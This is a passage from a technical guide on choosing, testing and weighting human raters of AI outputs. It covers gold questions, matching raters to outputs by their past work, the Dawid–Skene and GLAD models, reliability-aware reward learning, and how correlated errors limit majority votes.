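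Some published advice recommends far fewer than 120 questions. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied how many gold questions are enough when a crowd estimates numbers such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) summarises their rule of thumb for scoring workers on gold questions alone, which is that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels each worker provides. A rater who will give 400 ratings would then get 20 gold questions. That rule is much too lenient for deciding whether one person may check drug doses alone, because it is meant for combining many people's estimates, where a mistake about one worker matters less.

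### Where gold questions go wrong

The answer key to gold questions can be wrong. *SemStyle* (2018), which presents a system that writes image captions, used a crowdsourcing platform that required raters to get at least 70% of its gold questions right, and revised or removed the few that raters consistently missed. If several otherwise strong raters miss the same question, the developer should check the answer before blaming the raters.

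*SemStyle* also added gold questions from items on which three raters had agreed. This adds questions with little extra work, but if all three raters believed the same fluently written mistake, it becomes the official answer, and a specialist who answers correctly loses a mark. For law or medicine, the answer should come from a statute, a published guideline or several specialists who answered separately.

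Raters can also learn to recognize test questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can work together to identify gold questions and take more care over them than over their normal work. This is easier when there are few gold questions, because the same ones keep coming up. The *SemStyle* project never showed a worker the same gold question twice, so the number of gold questions limited how many tasks each worker could complete.

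Unsupervised tests have another weakness now that applicants can paste the questions into a chatbot. A chatbot helps less if the developer chooses questions that current models get wrong. These questions also resemble the outputs for which the developer most needs a human rater.

Gold questions also cover only what somebody can verify. A lawyer's high score on questions about notice periods is at best weak evidence of how well they can judge whether a long reply is too blunt for a woman undergoing chemotherapy.

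### Why one overall score is not enough

Suppose a nurse and a civil servant each take a test with 60 medical questions and 60 on employment law. The nurse answers 57 medical questions and 33 legal ones correctly. The civil servant answers 45 of each correctly. Both score 90 out of 120, but the nurse is excellent at medicine and close to guessing at law, while the civil servant is fair at both. If the developer keeps only the total, it may ask the nurse to check the law in the dismissal reply.

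Separate scores for each subject require more questions. If the developer spreads 120 questions evenly over ten subjects, each subject gets 12. A rater who gets 10 of those 12 right has an estimated accuracy of 0.79, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.95. Asking 120 questions in every subject would take 1,200 questions per rater, which would be too expensive.

The developer can avoid most of the testing by testing people only in subjects where they might qualify. A nurse, for example, doesn't need to answer 120 questions on patent law. Other signals of expertise are therefore useful even when gold questions are available, because the developer can use them to decide which tests are worth running.

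### What InstructGPT's screening selected for

When screening raters for InstructGPT, released in 2022, OpenAI's researchers checked how well the raters' judgments agreed with their own. This is much like testing raters with gold questions, which have known answers, except that the raters were compared against the researchers' opinions rather than verified facts.

Coyne associates such a test with the extension role. For factual questions outside the designers' own field, it can turn away the best applicants.

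Suppose the researchers answer two-choice questions on employment law correctly 70% of the time, and a lawyer answers them correctly 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

The lawyer agrees with the researchers only 68% of the time, which is below InstructGPT's soft cut-off of 75%. Someone who knows no law but shares most of the researchers' assumptions could pass easily. Training on that person's ratings would then mostly reproduce the researchers' own misconceptions.

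This example shows why a developer should not use the same method for specialist subjects unless specialists in those subjects write the answers. It isn't evidence that OpenAI hired the wrong people, because InstructGPT's raters judged general helpfulness far more than points of employment law.

### Matching raters to outputs by their past work

Conference organisers rely on software that compares the text of a submitted paper with the reviewer's own publications, and they rarely test reviewers. Once the software is running, each extra comparison takes almost no effort, so it can score every reviewer against every paper.

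The simplest method counts the words that two texts share and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, so sharing "chemotherapy" raises the score more than sharing "result". This weighting is called TF-IDF. Newer methods use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related texts get similar lists. SPECTER, for example, learned to do this from citations between scientific papers.

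For a long time nobody could say which method was best, because there was little public data on reviewers' actual expertise. Stelmakh and colleagues built a dataset to provide it. They asked 58 computer science researchers to recall five to ten papers by other people that they had read in the past year, and to rate their own expertise in reviewing each one. This produced 477 scores for 463 different papers. An algorithm makes an error when it ranks two papers in the opposite order to the reviewer's own ratings.

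Stelmakh and colleagues looked separately at easy and hard pairs of papers. In an easy pair, the reviewer claimed high expertise (4 or more) in one paper and low expertise (2 or less) in the other. The algorithms put these pairs in the wrong order 12% to 30% of the time. In a hard pair, the reviewer claimed high expertise in both papers but slightly more in one, and the error rate was 36% to 43%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

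The easy cases matter more for coverage because they require an algorithm to tell qualified people from unqualified ones. Even the best algorithm confused the two about one time in eight. The best embedding method was the most accurate on easy cases, but the older method of counting words, applied to the full text of papers, did best on hard ones, although the margins of error overlapped.

One strength of the design is that participants had read the papers, whereas reviewers who bid for papers at a conference usually see only an abstract. Another is that participants had no pay or workload at stake. But the scores are still self-reports, so an algorithm that matched them perfectly would reproduce the researchers' opinions of their own expertise. The sample is also narrow, with 40% of participants from Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the dataset's creators worked, and 74% in the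 United States. Participants were encouraged to include papers that might fool an algorithm, so the error rates may be higher than on ordinary submissions.

A more basic limit for assigning raters is that the dataset only compares how well the same reviewer knows two different papers. A developer with a tenancy-law answer to evaluate also needs to know which of two raters can judge it better, and an algorithm can be good at one of these comparisons and poor at the other.

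### Newer matching methods

In the published version of the work, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2025) found that Specter2, an updated embedding method, did best when the algorithms saw only titles and abstracts. General-purpose language models did worse than the specialised methods.

Later methods have improved on these results. *RATE* uses a language model to extract keywords from each of a reviewer's recent papers, then matches the combined list to the submission. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid scoring reviewers by their single most similar paper, which can make a specialist in search systems look like a graph expert because they once co-authored a paper on graphs. Repeated keywords count for more in *RATE*, so a single paper on an unusual topic has less influence.

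In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start instead with the expertise needed to review each paper. A language model lists three to six kinds and marks one or two as core. The researchers then train a smaller model to classify a reviewer as suitable only if their publications show at least one core kind and one other. Finally, they train a faster matching program on that model's decisions. This resembles tagging an AI output with the kinds of expertise it requires and setting minimums for them.

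Across all the pairs in Stelmakh and colleagues' dataset, *MERIT* got the order right 81.6% of the time, *RATE* 80.1% and word counting 71.9%. These figures mix easy and hard cases, so they can't be compared with the earlier error rates. Still, *MERIT*'s improvement of about ten percentage points over word counting is substantial.

The gain is similar for predicting which of two reviewers knows a paper better. Yang and colleagues tested this on LR-Bench, the self-ratings collected for *RATE*. *MERIT* and *RATE* both got 75% of pairs right, compared with 66% for word counting. The test used only about 150 pairs, and it assumes that a self-rating of 4 means the same thing for different reviewers.

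A developer who skips these measurements and asks a language model whether each rater suits each output may end up with many unqualified raters. Yang and colleagues tested the equivalent for reviewers. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-Plus approved 96% of the reviewers who considered themselves suitable, but only 51% of all the people it approved considered themselves suitable. Having the model list the necessary expertise first raised the second figure to 58%. The specially trained model reached 62%, so 38% of the people it approved still did not consider themselves suitable.

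One reason for such mistakes is that people who work on the same subject can have different skills. In *Beyond Paper-to-Paper*, Pan, Ning and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer who publishes on the same topics as a submission but does theory, when the paper needs someone who can assess experiments. Their method keeps separate profiles for topics, methods and applications. It did best overall on three other reviewer datasets, but they did not test it on Stelmakh and colleagues' data. The same confusion could easily arise with AI outputs. For example, an economist who studies dismissals uses much of an employment lawyer's vocabulary but may not know what an employer must do before dismissing someone.

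None of these studies tested raters of AI outputs, and most raters have no publications to match. Liu and colleagues warn that their method may be less reliable for researchers with few publications. A programmer may have public code, but a doctor's or solicitor's most relevant work is usually confidential. Matching outputs to CVs instead mostly measures credentials again. Text matching is probably most useful for narrowing thousands of raters to a few dozen worth testing.

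### Combining the signals into one score

The developer needs to combine this evidence into one expertise score for each rater in each subject. Adding up points for a degree, a good interview and a test result is simple, but it counts the same thing several times. A confident lawyer with a good CV, for example, may do well on all three for the same reason.

A sounder method is to predict how a person will do on gold questions from their credentials, interview and text matching, then correct the prediction with their actual results. The developer bases the prediction on raters it has already tested. If licensed nurses who interviewed well average 75% on medical gold questions, the next nurse like them starts with an estimate of 75%. A regression or other statistical model can combine all the signals into one prediction without double counting.

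Call the starting estimate m, and let n₀ be the number of gold questions it is worth. After k right answers out of n, the score is

score = (n₀m + k) / (n₀ + n)

The earlier uniform prior is a special case, with m = 0.5 and n₀ = 2. It treats a nurse and a passer-by as equally likely to know medicine, which wastes information. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated workers whose reliability followed a Beta distribution with an average of about 0.53. If a developer's raters followed that distribution, 7 right out of 8 would give an estimate of 0.76, rather than the 0.80 given by the uniform prior.

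The value of n₀ depends on how much people with the same profile differ in true accuracy. If v is the variance of their accuracies,

n₀ = m(1 − m) / v − 1

If nurses with this profile have an average accuracy of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1, n₀ is about 18, so the profile provides about as much information as 18 gold questions. It would provide less if their accuracy varied more. Chance makes scores on short tests vary more than the nurses' true accuracy does, so the developer has to remove that extra variation when estimating the variance v.

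The table shows invented results, with n₀ set at 18 throughout:

| Rater and subject | Starting estimate | Gold questions right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, medicine | 0.75 | 7 of 8 | 0.79 |
| Nurse, employment law | 0.55 | 7 of 8 | 0.65 |
| Solicitor, employment law | 0.85 | 5 of 8 | 0.78 |
| Nurse, employment law, longer test | 0.55 | 70 of 80 | 0.82 |
| Solicitor, employment law, longer test | 0.85 | 50 of 80 | 0.67 |

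Suppose a solicitor and a nurse take a test of legal knowledge, and the nurse does better. A ranking that combines credentials with test results would still place the solicitor higher in law after eight questions, because so few answers are weak evidence compared with a legal career. If the nurse still leads after eighty questions, she would rank higher. She may have learned the law during years as a union representative, which her nursing licence would not show.

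Starting estimates of expertise can be unfair to applicants whom the developer rejects without testing. They can also be wrong, because the developer has results only for the people it chose to test. Testing a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject helps with both problems. It also makes sense to give more gold questions to raters whose estimated expertise is near the minimum for a subject, since a few more answers could change the decision.

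Scores from different kinds of test also need a common scale. An accuracy of 0.79 means less with two possible answers than with four, since guessing alone gives 0.5 in one case and 0.25 in the other. If c is the accuracy of someone who guesses, the developer can use

adjusted score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

which gives 0.58 with two answers and 0.72 with four. The minimums for each skill have to use the same scale.

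A person who doesn't meet a minimum requirement, such as reading Polish for the dismissal reply, still gets a score of 0, and so should anyone who says they can't judge the output. For everyone else, the developer should store the number of gold questions beside the score. A score of 0.79 looks the same in an assignment table whether it is based on 8 questions or 200, but it is much more likely to be badly wrong if it is based on 8. Once work begins, the developer can use agreement with other raters to refine the scores.

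## Estimating expertise from the ratings themselves

Once several raters have judged the same outputs, a developer can learn about each rater from who agrees with whom, even if nobody knows the right answers.

Suppose three raters say whether replies state the law correctly, yes or no, and make their mistakes independently. The agreement between two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ is then the same sum as for the lawyer and InstructGPT's researchers:

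agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the first and second raters agree on 74% of replies, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the developer can solve three equations for the three raters' accuracies and get 90%, 80% and 70%. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% also fit, because three raters who are usually wrong agree just as often as three who are usually right. The developer therefore has to assume that most raters do better than chance, and if that assumption is false, the estimates can be exactly reversed.

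### The Dawid and Skene method

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. The steps are:

1. Guess each answer, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater matches them.
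3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who matched more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives each reply a probability that its correct rating is yes. From then on, a rater who said yes to a reply with a 64% probability gets credit for 0.64 of a correct rating.

Here is an invented case with three raters and five replies:

| Reply | Ada | Ben | Cal | Majority |
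|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No |

In the first round, Ada matches the majority on four replies out of five, so her estimated accuracy is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Ben and Cal each match it on three, which gives 60%, or 1.5 to 1. On replies 1 to 4, Ben and Cal disagree, so their votes cancel out and Ada's answer has odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. On reply 5, Ada says yes and the other two say no. The odds of yes are 4 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 1.78 to 1, or 64%, so Ada's answer is now rated more likely than the majority's.

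In the second round, Ada earns 0.8 for each of the first four replies and 0.64 for the fifth, a total of 3.84 out of 5, or 77%. Ben earns 0.8 for each of the two replies on which he agreed with Ada, 0.2 for each of the two on which he disagreed with both Ada and Cal, and 0.36 for the fifth. His total is 2.36, or 47%, and so is Cal's. The probability of a yes on reply 5 rises to 81%.

If the rounds continue, Ada's estimate climbs towards 100% and the other two fall to 40%, so the method ends up copying Ada's ratings. She may deserve that trust, but five replies are far too few to tell, and the only evidence is that she agreed with one colleague or the other on four of them.

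The example gives each rater one accuracy and assumes that yes and no are equally common. Dawid and Skene's full method estimates how common each verdict is, and gives each rater a table of error rates, usually known as a confusion matrix. A generous rater might pass 95% of correct replies but catch only half of the wrong ones, and a single accuracy would hide that. If πₜ is the share of outputs whose true verdict is t, and Cⱼ(t, k) is the chance that rater j answers k when the truth is t, step 3 becomes

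P(true verdict is t) ∝ πₜ × the product of Cⱼ(t, rater j's answer) over everyone who rated the output

Step 2 then sets Cⱼ(t, k) to the share of rater j's answers that were k, weighting each answer by the current probability that its output is a t.

Each round makes the observed ratings at least as probable under the model as the previous round did. But the rounds can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting guesses matter. The model also assumes that raters behave the same way throughout and that, given the true answer, their errors are independent.

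### Why one good rater can outweigh five

Suppose either A or B is the better response, with even odds before anyone rates, and a rater picks the better one with probability p. The rater picks A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1 − p if B is. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p). If errors are independent, the multipliers for all the raters multiply together. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, in which each vote counts for

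weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 has a weight of zero. A rater below 0.5 has a negative weight, so their vote is evidence for the other response. One rater at 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and outweighs five raters at 0.6, who have weights of 0.405 each, or 2.03 together.

When all five disagree with the good rater, the odds that the good rater is right are only 9 to 7.6, or 54%, so a developer would benefit from another opinion. Over many outputs, though, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the good rater, while a vote that counts all six equally and breaks ties with a coin toss is right only 77% of the time.

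In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this weighting is the best possible rule. The proof assumes that raters' errors are independent and their true accuracies are known, but a developer has only estimates of those accuracies. The rater who got 7 of 8 gold questions right had a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.97, which corresponds to weights from 0.08 to 3.5. A rater with a perfect record on a few outputs would get an infinite weight, which is a good reason to pull accuracy estimates based on short records towards the average.

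### Harder outputs and narrower skills

One accuracy per rater treats every output as equally hard. A rater who gets difficult outputs can then look worse than one who gets easy ones. GLAD, a model that Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gives each rater a skill α and each output an easiness β:

P(rater is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

On an output of easiness 3, a specialist with a skill of 2 is right 99.8% of the time, and a generalist with a skill of 1 is right 95% of the time. On an output of easiness 1, they are right 88% and 73% of the time. At an easiness of 0.1, they are right 55% and 52% of the time, so neither rater's answer is much evidence of the correct one, and a mistake barely lowers a rater's estimated skill.

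Whitehill and colleagues simulated fifty raters labeling 1,000 images, half of them hard. Their method, GLAD, got 4.5% of the images wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. They report 25 good raters for each bad one, but a majority vote could hardly do so badly with that many good raters. Its error rate fits a pool with the ratio reversed, which would make the simulation a test of finding a few good raters among many bad ones.

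GLAD also did better than a majority vote on labels from real people. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's results matched the judgment of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote. However, each photograph had about 22 labels, and few AI outputs get close to that many ratings.

Whitehill and colleagues compare GLAD to item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, but with the correct answers missing. A common item response formula is

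P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b the item's difficulty, and a how sharply the item separates strong candidates from weak ones. The two formulas treat trick questions differently. In GLAD, a rater with any positive skill never does worse than a coin toss, however hard the output. In the item response formula, people whose ability is below the difficulty are usually wrong, which is what happens when a fluent error fools non-experts. But an examiner has an answer key, and without one a question that fools nearly everybody looks like an easy question with a different answer.

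Skill also varies by subject. The simplest way to account for this is to estimate each rater's accuracy separately for each subject, such as employment law or medicine, as some of the models reviewed in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) do with topics. A multidimensional model needs no subject tags. It gives each rater several hidden skills and each output a matching list of demands, then replaces αβ with α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + α₃β₃ + …. The results can reveal that two groups of raters are good at different things, but a person still has to work out what those things are.

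Richer models need far more data. Suppose 200 raters judge 10,000 outputs, with three ratings for each output. That makes 30,000 ratings, or 150 per rater:

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Ratings per number |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy per rater | 200 | 150 |
| Dawid and Skene, yes or no | 400 | 75 |
| One accuracy per rater in each of ten subjects | 2,000 | 15 |
| Dawid and Skene, seven-point scale | 8,400 | 3.6 |
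| GLAD | 10,200 | 2.9 |
| Three hidden skills | 30,600 | 1.0 |

Even with verified answers, 150 ratings would determine an accuracy of 80% only to within about 6 percentage points, and 15 ratings only to within about 20. Both margins are wider when the answers are estimated instead. GLAD's average is a little misleading, because each rater's skill is still estimated from 150 ratings and only the easiness values have as few as three each.

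*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) warns that the Dawid and Skene method is of limited use with the usual three or five labels per item. With one label per item it fails completely, because each rater's own vote is the majority and so every rater looks perfect. When data are scarce, a developer can start each rater's estimate at the average for similar raters, as with the nurse's starting estimate for gold questions, or let raters share a table of error rates. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) developed the shared-table approach because separate tables overfitted.

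### Learning reliability and rewards together

A reward model eases the shortage of repeated ratings. Because it pools what it learns across similar responses, a developer can compare each rater with the model's predictions even if no two raters saw the same pair. Researchers usually do this by adding one number per rater, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

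If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, a rater with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 guesses. A rater with β = −1 picks A 12% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the β values together.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to existing datasets without using gold questions. On 250,249 comparisons of which of two faces looked older, allowing for rater quality raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.01% to 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions, so there was little left to gain. On a smaller dataset about how hard passages are to read, the share rose from 68.04% to 69.59%. An older method, Crowd-BT, reached 70.02%, but it needs gold questions to set its starting values. The benefit was much clearer when Shejole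 and colleagues added enough artificial spammers to make up 44% of the pool. These tests ranked fixed sets of faces and passages, so they don't show how well a reward model would judge new AI responses.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested reliability estimates directly on AI outputs. They applied the Dawid and Skene method to 10,461 pairs of responses rated by 227 people, some of them domain experts. They then trained models on the inferred preferences, giving less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, a Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though the model improved slightly on another benchmark.

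It is unclear how much of the Llama gain came from identifying good raters, because part of it probably came from discounting disputed pairs. The method labelled 29% of the pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under a simple vote. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs that raters had marked as least certain, the win rate reached 45.2%, about half the gain. The Llama model also improved on a second dataset that had no rater identities, where the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in. In the first dataset, most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a developer should check how many ratings a score is based on before dismissing anyone.

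Huang and colleagues estimate reliability first and train afterwards. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between the two. It uses the model's current predictions to calculate the chance that each rating is correct, trains on the ratings in proportion, and then sets each rater's reliability to the average chance for that person's ratings. If the model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better and the rater's reliability is 0.8, the chance that the rating is correct is

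(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90

This gives useful estimates without repeated ratings, but each rater's estimated reliability now depends partly on the model they are training. If the model has already learned an error, a specialist who corrects it will receive a lower reliability estimate.

Two-way comparisons also carry little information about reliability. *REALM* (2026) learned one expertise number per rater while training a language model, and ranked the raters correctly in all fifteen tests. But on a task with only two possible answers, it estimated a reliable rater's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. A developer could use scores like these to rank raters, but not to check whether someone meets a minimum of 0.6.

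### When most raters share a misconception

Suppose a lawyer and four non-experts judge 100 replies about dismissal. All five judge 60 of them correctly. The other 40 repeat a popular myth about notice periods, which the lawyer spots every time and the non-experts all believe.

The majority vote is wrong on those 40 replies, and the method marks everyone against it:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
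|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 100% | 60% |
| Each non-expert | 60% | 100% |

Further rounds make this worse. Even if the developer avoids infinite weights with the (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula, each non-expert gets a weight of 4.6 and the lawyer gets 0.4. On the next reply containing the myth, the vote is 18.5 to 0.4, and the method reports the wrong answer as practically certain. More replies of the same kind don't correct the error, and the four non-experts' perfect agreement looks like a sign of quality.

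The formula multiplies the odds once for each of the four raters, but four people who learned the same myth from the same place provide about as much evidence as one.

If the myth affected 60 replies out of 100, the lawyer's estimated accuracy would be 40% and the weight would be negative. The method would then count the lawyer's opinion as evidence for the opposite answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in simulations that learned a reward and each rater's reliability together. Training found the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who consistently preferred the worse option, but in none with one reliable rater and three consistently wrong ones. In a larger test with ten raters, the scores of the reliable and the wrong raters swapped signs once the wrong ones outnumbered the reliable ones. These simulations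 are an extreme case, since real misconceptions rarely cover every question, but the lawyer example shows that the misconception need not affect even half the outputs.

### What gold questions and credentials can repair

Ten gold questions are enough to fix the lawyer example if six are ordinary and four involve the myth. The lawyer gets all ten right, which gives an estimated accuracy of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40. Each non-expert gets six right, which gives an estimated accuracy of 7/12 and a weight of 0.34. The four non-experts have a combined weight of 1.35, so when the lawyer disagrees with them about the myth, the lawyer now has a 74% chance of being right.

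Weights can also be based on credentials. If lawyers average 90% on such questions and people without legal training average 60%, the weights are 2.20 and 1.62, and the lawyer has a 64% chance of being right.

Both repairs work only if the developer keeps the scores fixed. Suppose the developer uses the gold scores as a starting point and lets the method revise them on the 100 unverified replies. After one revision, the estimated chance that the lawyer is right on the disputed replies falls from 74% to 24%, and after another it is close to zero. A prior based on credentials has the same problem. The nurse's profile counted as much as 18 gold questions, far too few to outweigh 100 replies on which four people agree. In this example, even a prior equivalent to 500 questions is too weak, but one equivalent to 1,000 is strong enough.

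Another option is to verify some of the replies in the batch and hold those answers fixed while the method runs, which Whitehill and colleagues call "clamping". Clamping 10 of the 40 disputed replies only lowers the non-experts' estimated accuracy to 90% and raises the lawyer's to 70%. Even with 25 clamped, the method gives the non-experts' answer on the other 15.

Starting from gold answers is normal practice. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, used 400 human labels to set the starting values for Dawid and Skene's method, along with a prior that favoured accurate raters. Its raters were two AI classifiers, so no group could outvote an expert, but the same approach could fail with a crowd, where a group could. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a safer method for image labels, which estimates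 raters' accuracies from a small set of expert answers and then uses those accuracies to infer the remaining labels.

Fixed scores can also fail. If the myth appears in only 4% of replies, ten gold questions drawn at random won't include it about two-thirds of the time, and the non-experts will then score as well as the lawyer. The developer should ask specialists which mistakes laypeople make in their field and write gold questions about those. Even with roughly accurate scores, eight non-experts with a weight of 0.34 each would outvote the lawyer, because the method counts their shared mistake eight times. If no lawyer rated the reply, there is no correct vote to weight more heavily. For outputs with a high harm tag, excluding non-experts from the vote on the law is safer.

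### Raters who differ in values

All these methods assume that each output has one correct verdict. Suppose ten people judge whether replies to cancer patients should be blunter or gentler, and six consistently prefer blunt replies and four gentle ones. The Dawid and Skene method would estimate that the six are nearly always right and the four nearly always wrong, and would assign a very high probability to blunt being better.

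For questions like this, the developer should record the split, or estimate what different people want. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called LoRe that learns a few shared reward functions and gives each rater their own weights on them. If one function measures warmth and another brevity, a rater's reward for a response is

w₁ × warmth + w₂ × brevity

A low w₁ means that the rater cares less about warmth, and says nothing about competence.

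Comparisons can hide these differences. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the totals look the same as if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that two-way comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. LoRe uses two-way comparisons, but each one is linked to the rater who made it, which makes it possible to look for patterns across a person's choices. A developer who wants to learn about raters' values should at least keep rater identities and collect many comparisons from each person.

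Some disagreement between raters reflects neither skill nor values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes answer without having a real preference, or form a weak one because of how the question was asked. Showing raters the same pair again a few weeks later would help find these cases, since a rater with a settled view should usually give the same answer.

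However, repeated ratings can't show whether a consistent opinion reflects a value or a misconception. The four non-experts would repeat their mistake about notice periods as consistently as the patients' panel would repeat its preference in tone, and the two sets of ratings could look identical. The developer has to decide whether the question has a correct answer before fitting any model, which is another reason to ask about the law and the tone separately.

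## Setting the number of raters and checking that enough are qualified

Weighting raters' votes by skill helps only if enough skilled people have voted. Before rating starts, a developer has to set the number of raters for each output and check that the pool has enough qualified raters to cover every output.

### How many raters match one expert

Suppose each rater judges whether an answer about a drug dose is correct, is right with probability p, and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

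P(majority of three is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.7 this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. The same calculation for other accuracies and larger groups gives:

| Accuracy of each rater | One rater | Three | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

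A majority vote of nine raters with an accuracy of 0.7 each matches one expert with an accuracy of 0.9. At 0.6 it takes about forty raters, and at 0.8 three are nearly enough, so a modest gain in each rater's accuracy can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed.

When each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority verdict less accurate. If three raters are each right 45% of the time, their majority verdict is right 43% of the time. Laypeople can easily be this inaccurate when an answer contains a fluently written mistake, and a developer who responds by assigning more of them makes a wrong verdict more likely.

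These calculations apply to questions with a correct answer. If the developer wants to know what share of Polish speakers would find a reply cold, the number of raters it needs depends on the margin of error it will accept. A panel of three is almost useless for this, while a random panel of about 100 people gives a margin of roughly 10 percentage points either way.

### When raters make the same mistakes

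Real raters' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose each of nine raters is right 80% of the time on most outputs, but only 30% of the time on the 20% of outputs that repeat a popular myth. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of the nine would be right on about 90% of outputs, but in this case it is right on about 80%.

Adding more raters barely changes that figure. A very large crowd would get almost every ordinary output right and almost every myth wrong, so it would also score 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

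*Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent raters a group is worth. If γ is the correlation between two raters' errors, n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

which can never exceed 1/γ. In the myth example γ is about 0.19, so nine raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no crowd is worth more than about five. The formula describes how tightly the votes cluster, and a crowd that believes a myth clusters around the wrong answer. It is therefore a guide to how much evidence the developer has, not a guarantee of accuracy.

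Several studies have measured this correlation in AI models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine models' errors was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges even when all ten agreed, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used correlations measured between models from different families to calculate the error rate of a majority vote. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the majority would still be wrong between about 4%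 and 18% of the time, even with an unlimited number of votes.

People may share fewer mistakes than language models do, especially if they trained in different places. They may also share just as many, if they all learned from the same rating guidelines or consult the same chatbot. A developer can find out from its gold questions. If two raters are each wrong on 20% of them, independent mistakes would coincide on 4%. If both are wrong on 10%, the correlation is

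(0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375

and three such raters are worth only 1.7. A hospital pharmacist and a family doctor will probably overlap less than two pharmacists from the same hospital, so the developer can sometimes gain more by varying the raters than by adding one.

### One trusted expert or several

Some teams don't set a quota. Hamel Husain, who writes about testing AI products, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". This could be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents (hamel.dev, *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?*, 2025). The expert can take advice but has the final word on quality, which prevents conflicts between raters and long arguments about standards.

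Husain offers this as practical advice and gives no measurements. The majority-vote table partly supports it: one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 does as well as a majority vote of nine raters with an accuracy of 0.7. The advice also suits the extension role, where raters apply the designers' standard, because a small team can act more easily on one consistent standard than on three conflicting ones.

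The weakness is that nobody can notice the expert's mistakes. If the psychologist holds an outdated view of a treatment, that view becomes the company's standard. Experts disagree often enough for this to matter, as GDPval's graders did.

A second expert can reveal which verdicts are doubtful. Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of two-choice questions, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. If a third expert settles the remaining 18%, the final verdicts are right 97% of the time, the same as with a panel of three. The developer pays for an average of 2.18 ratings per output instead of 3.

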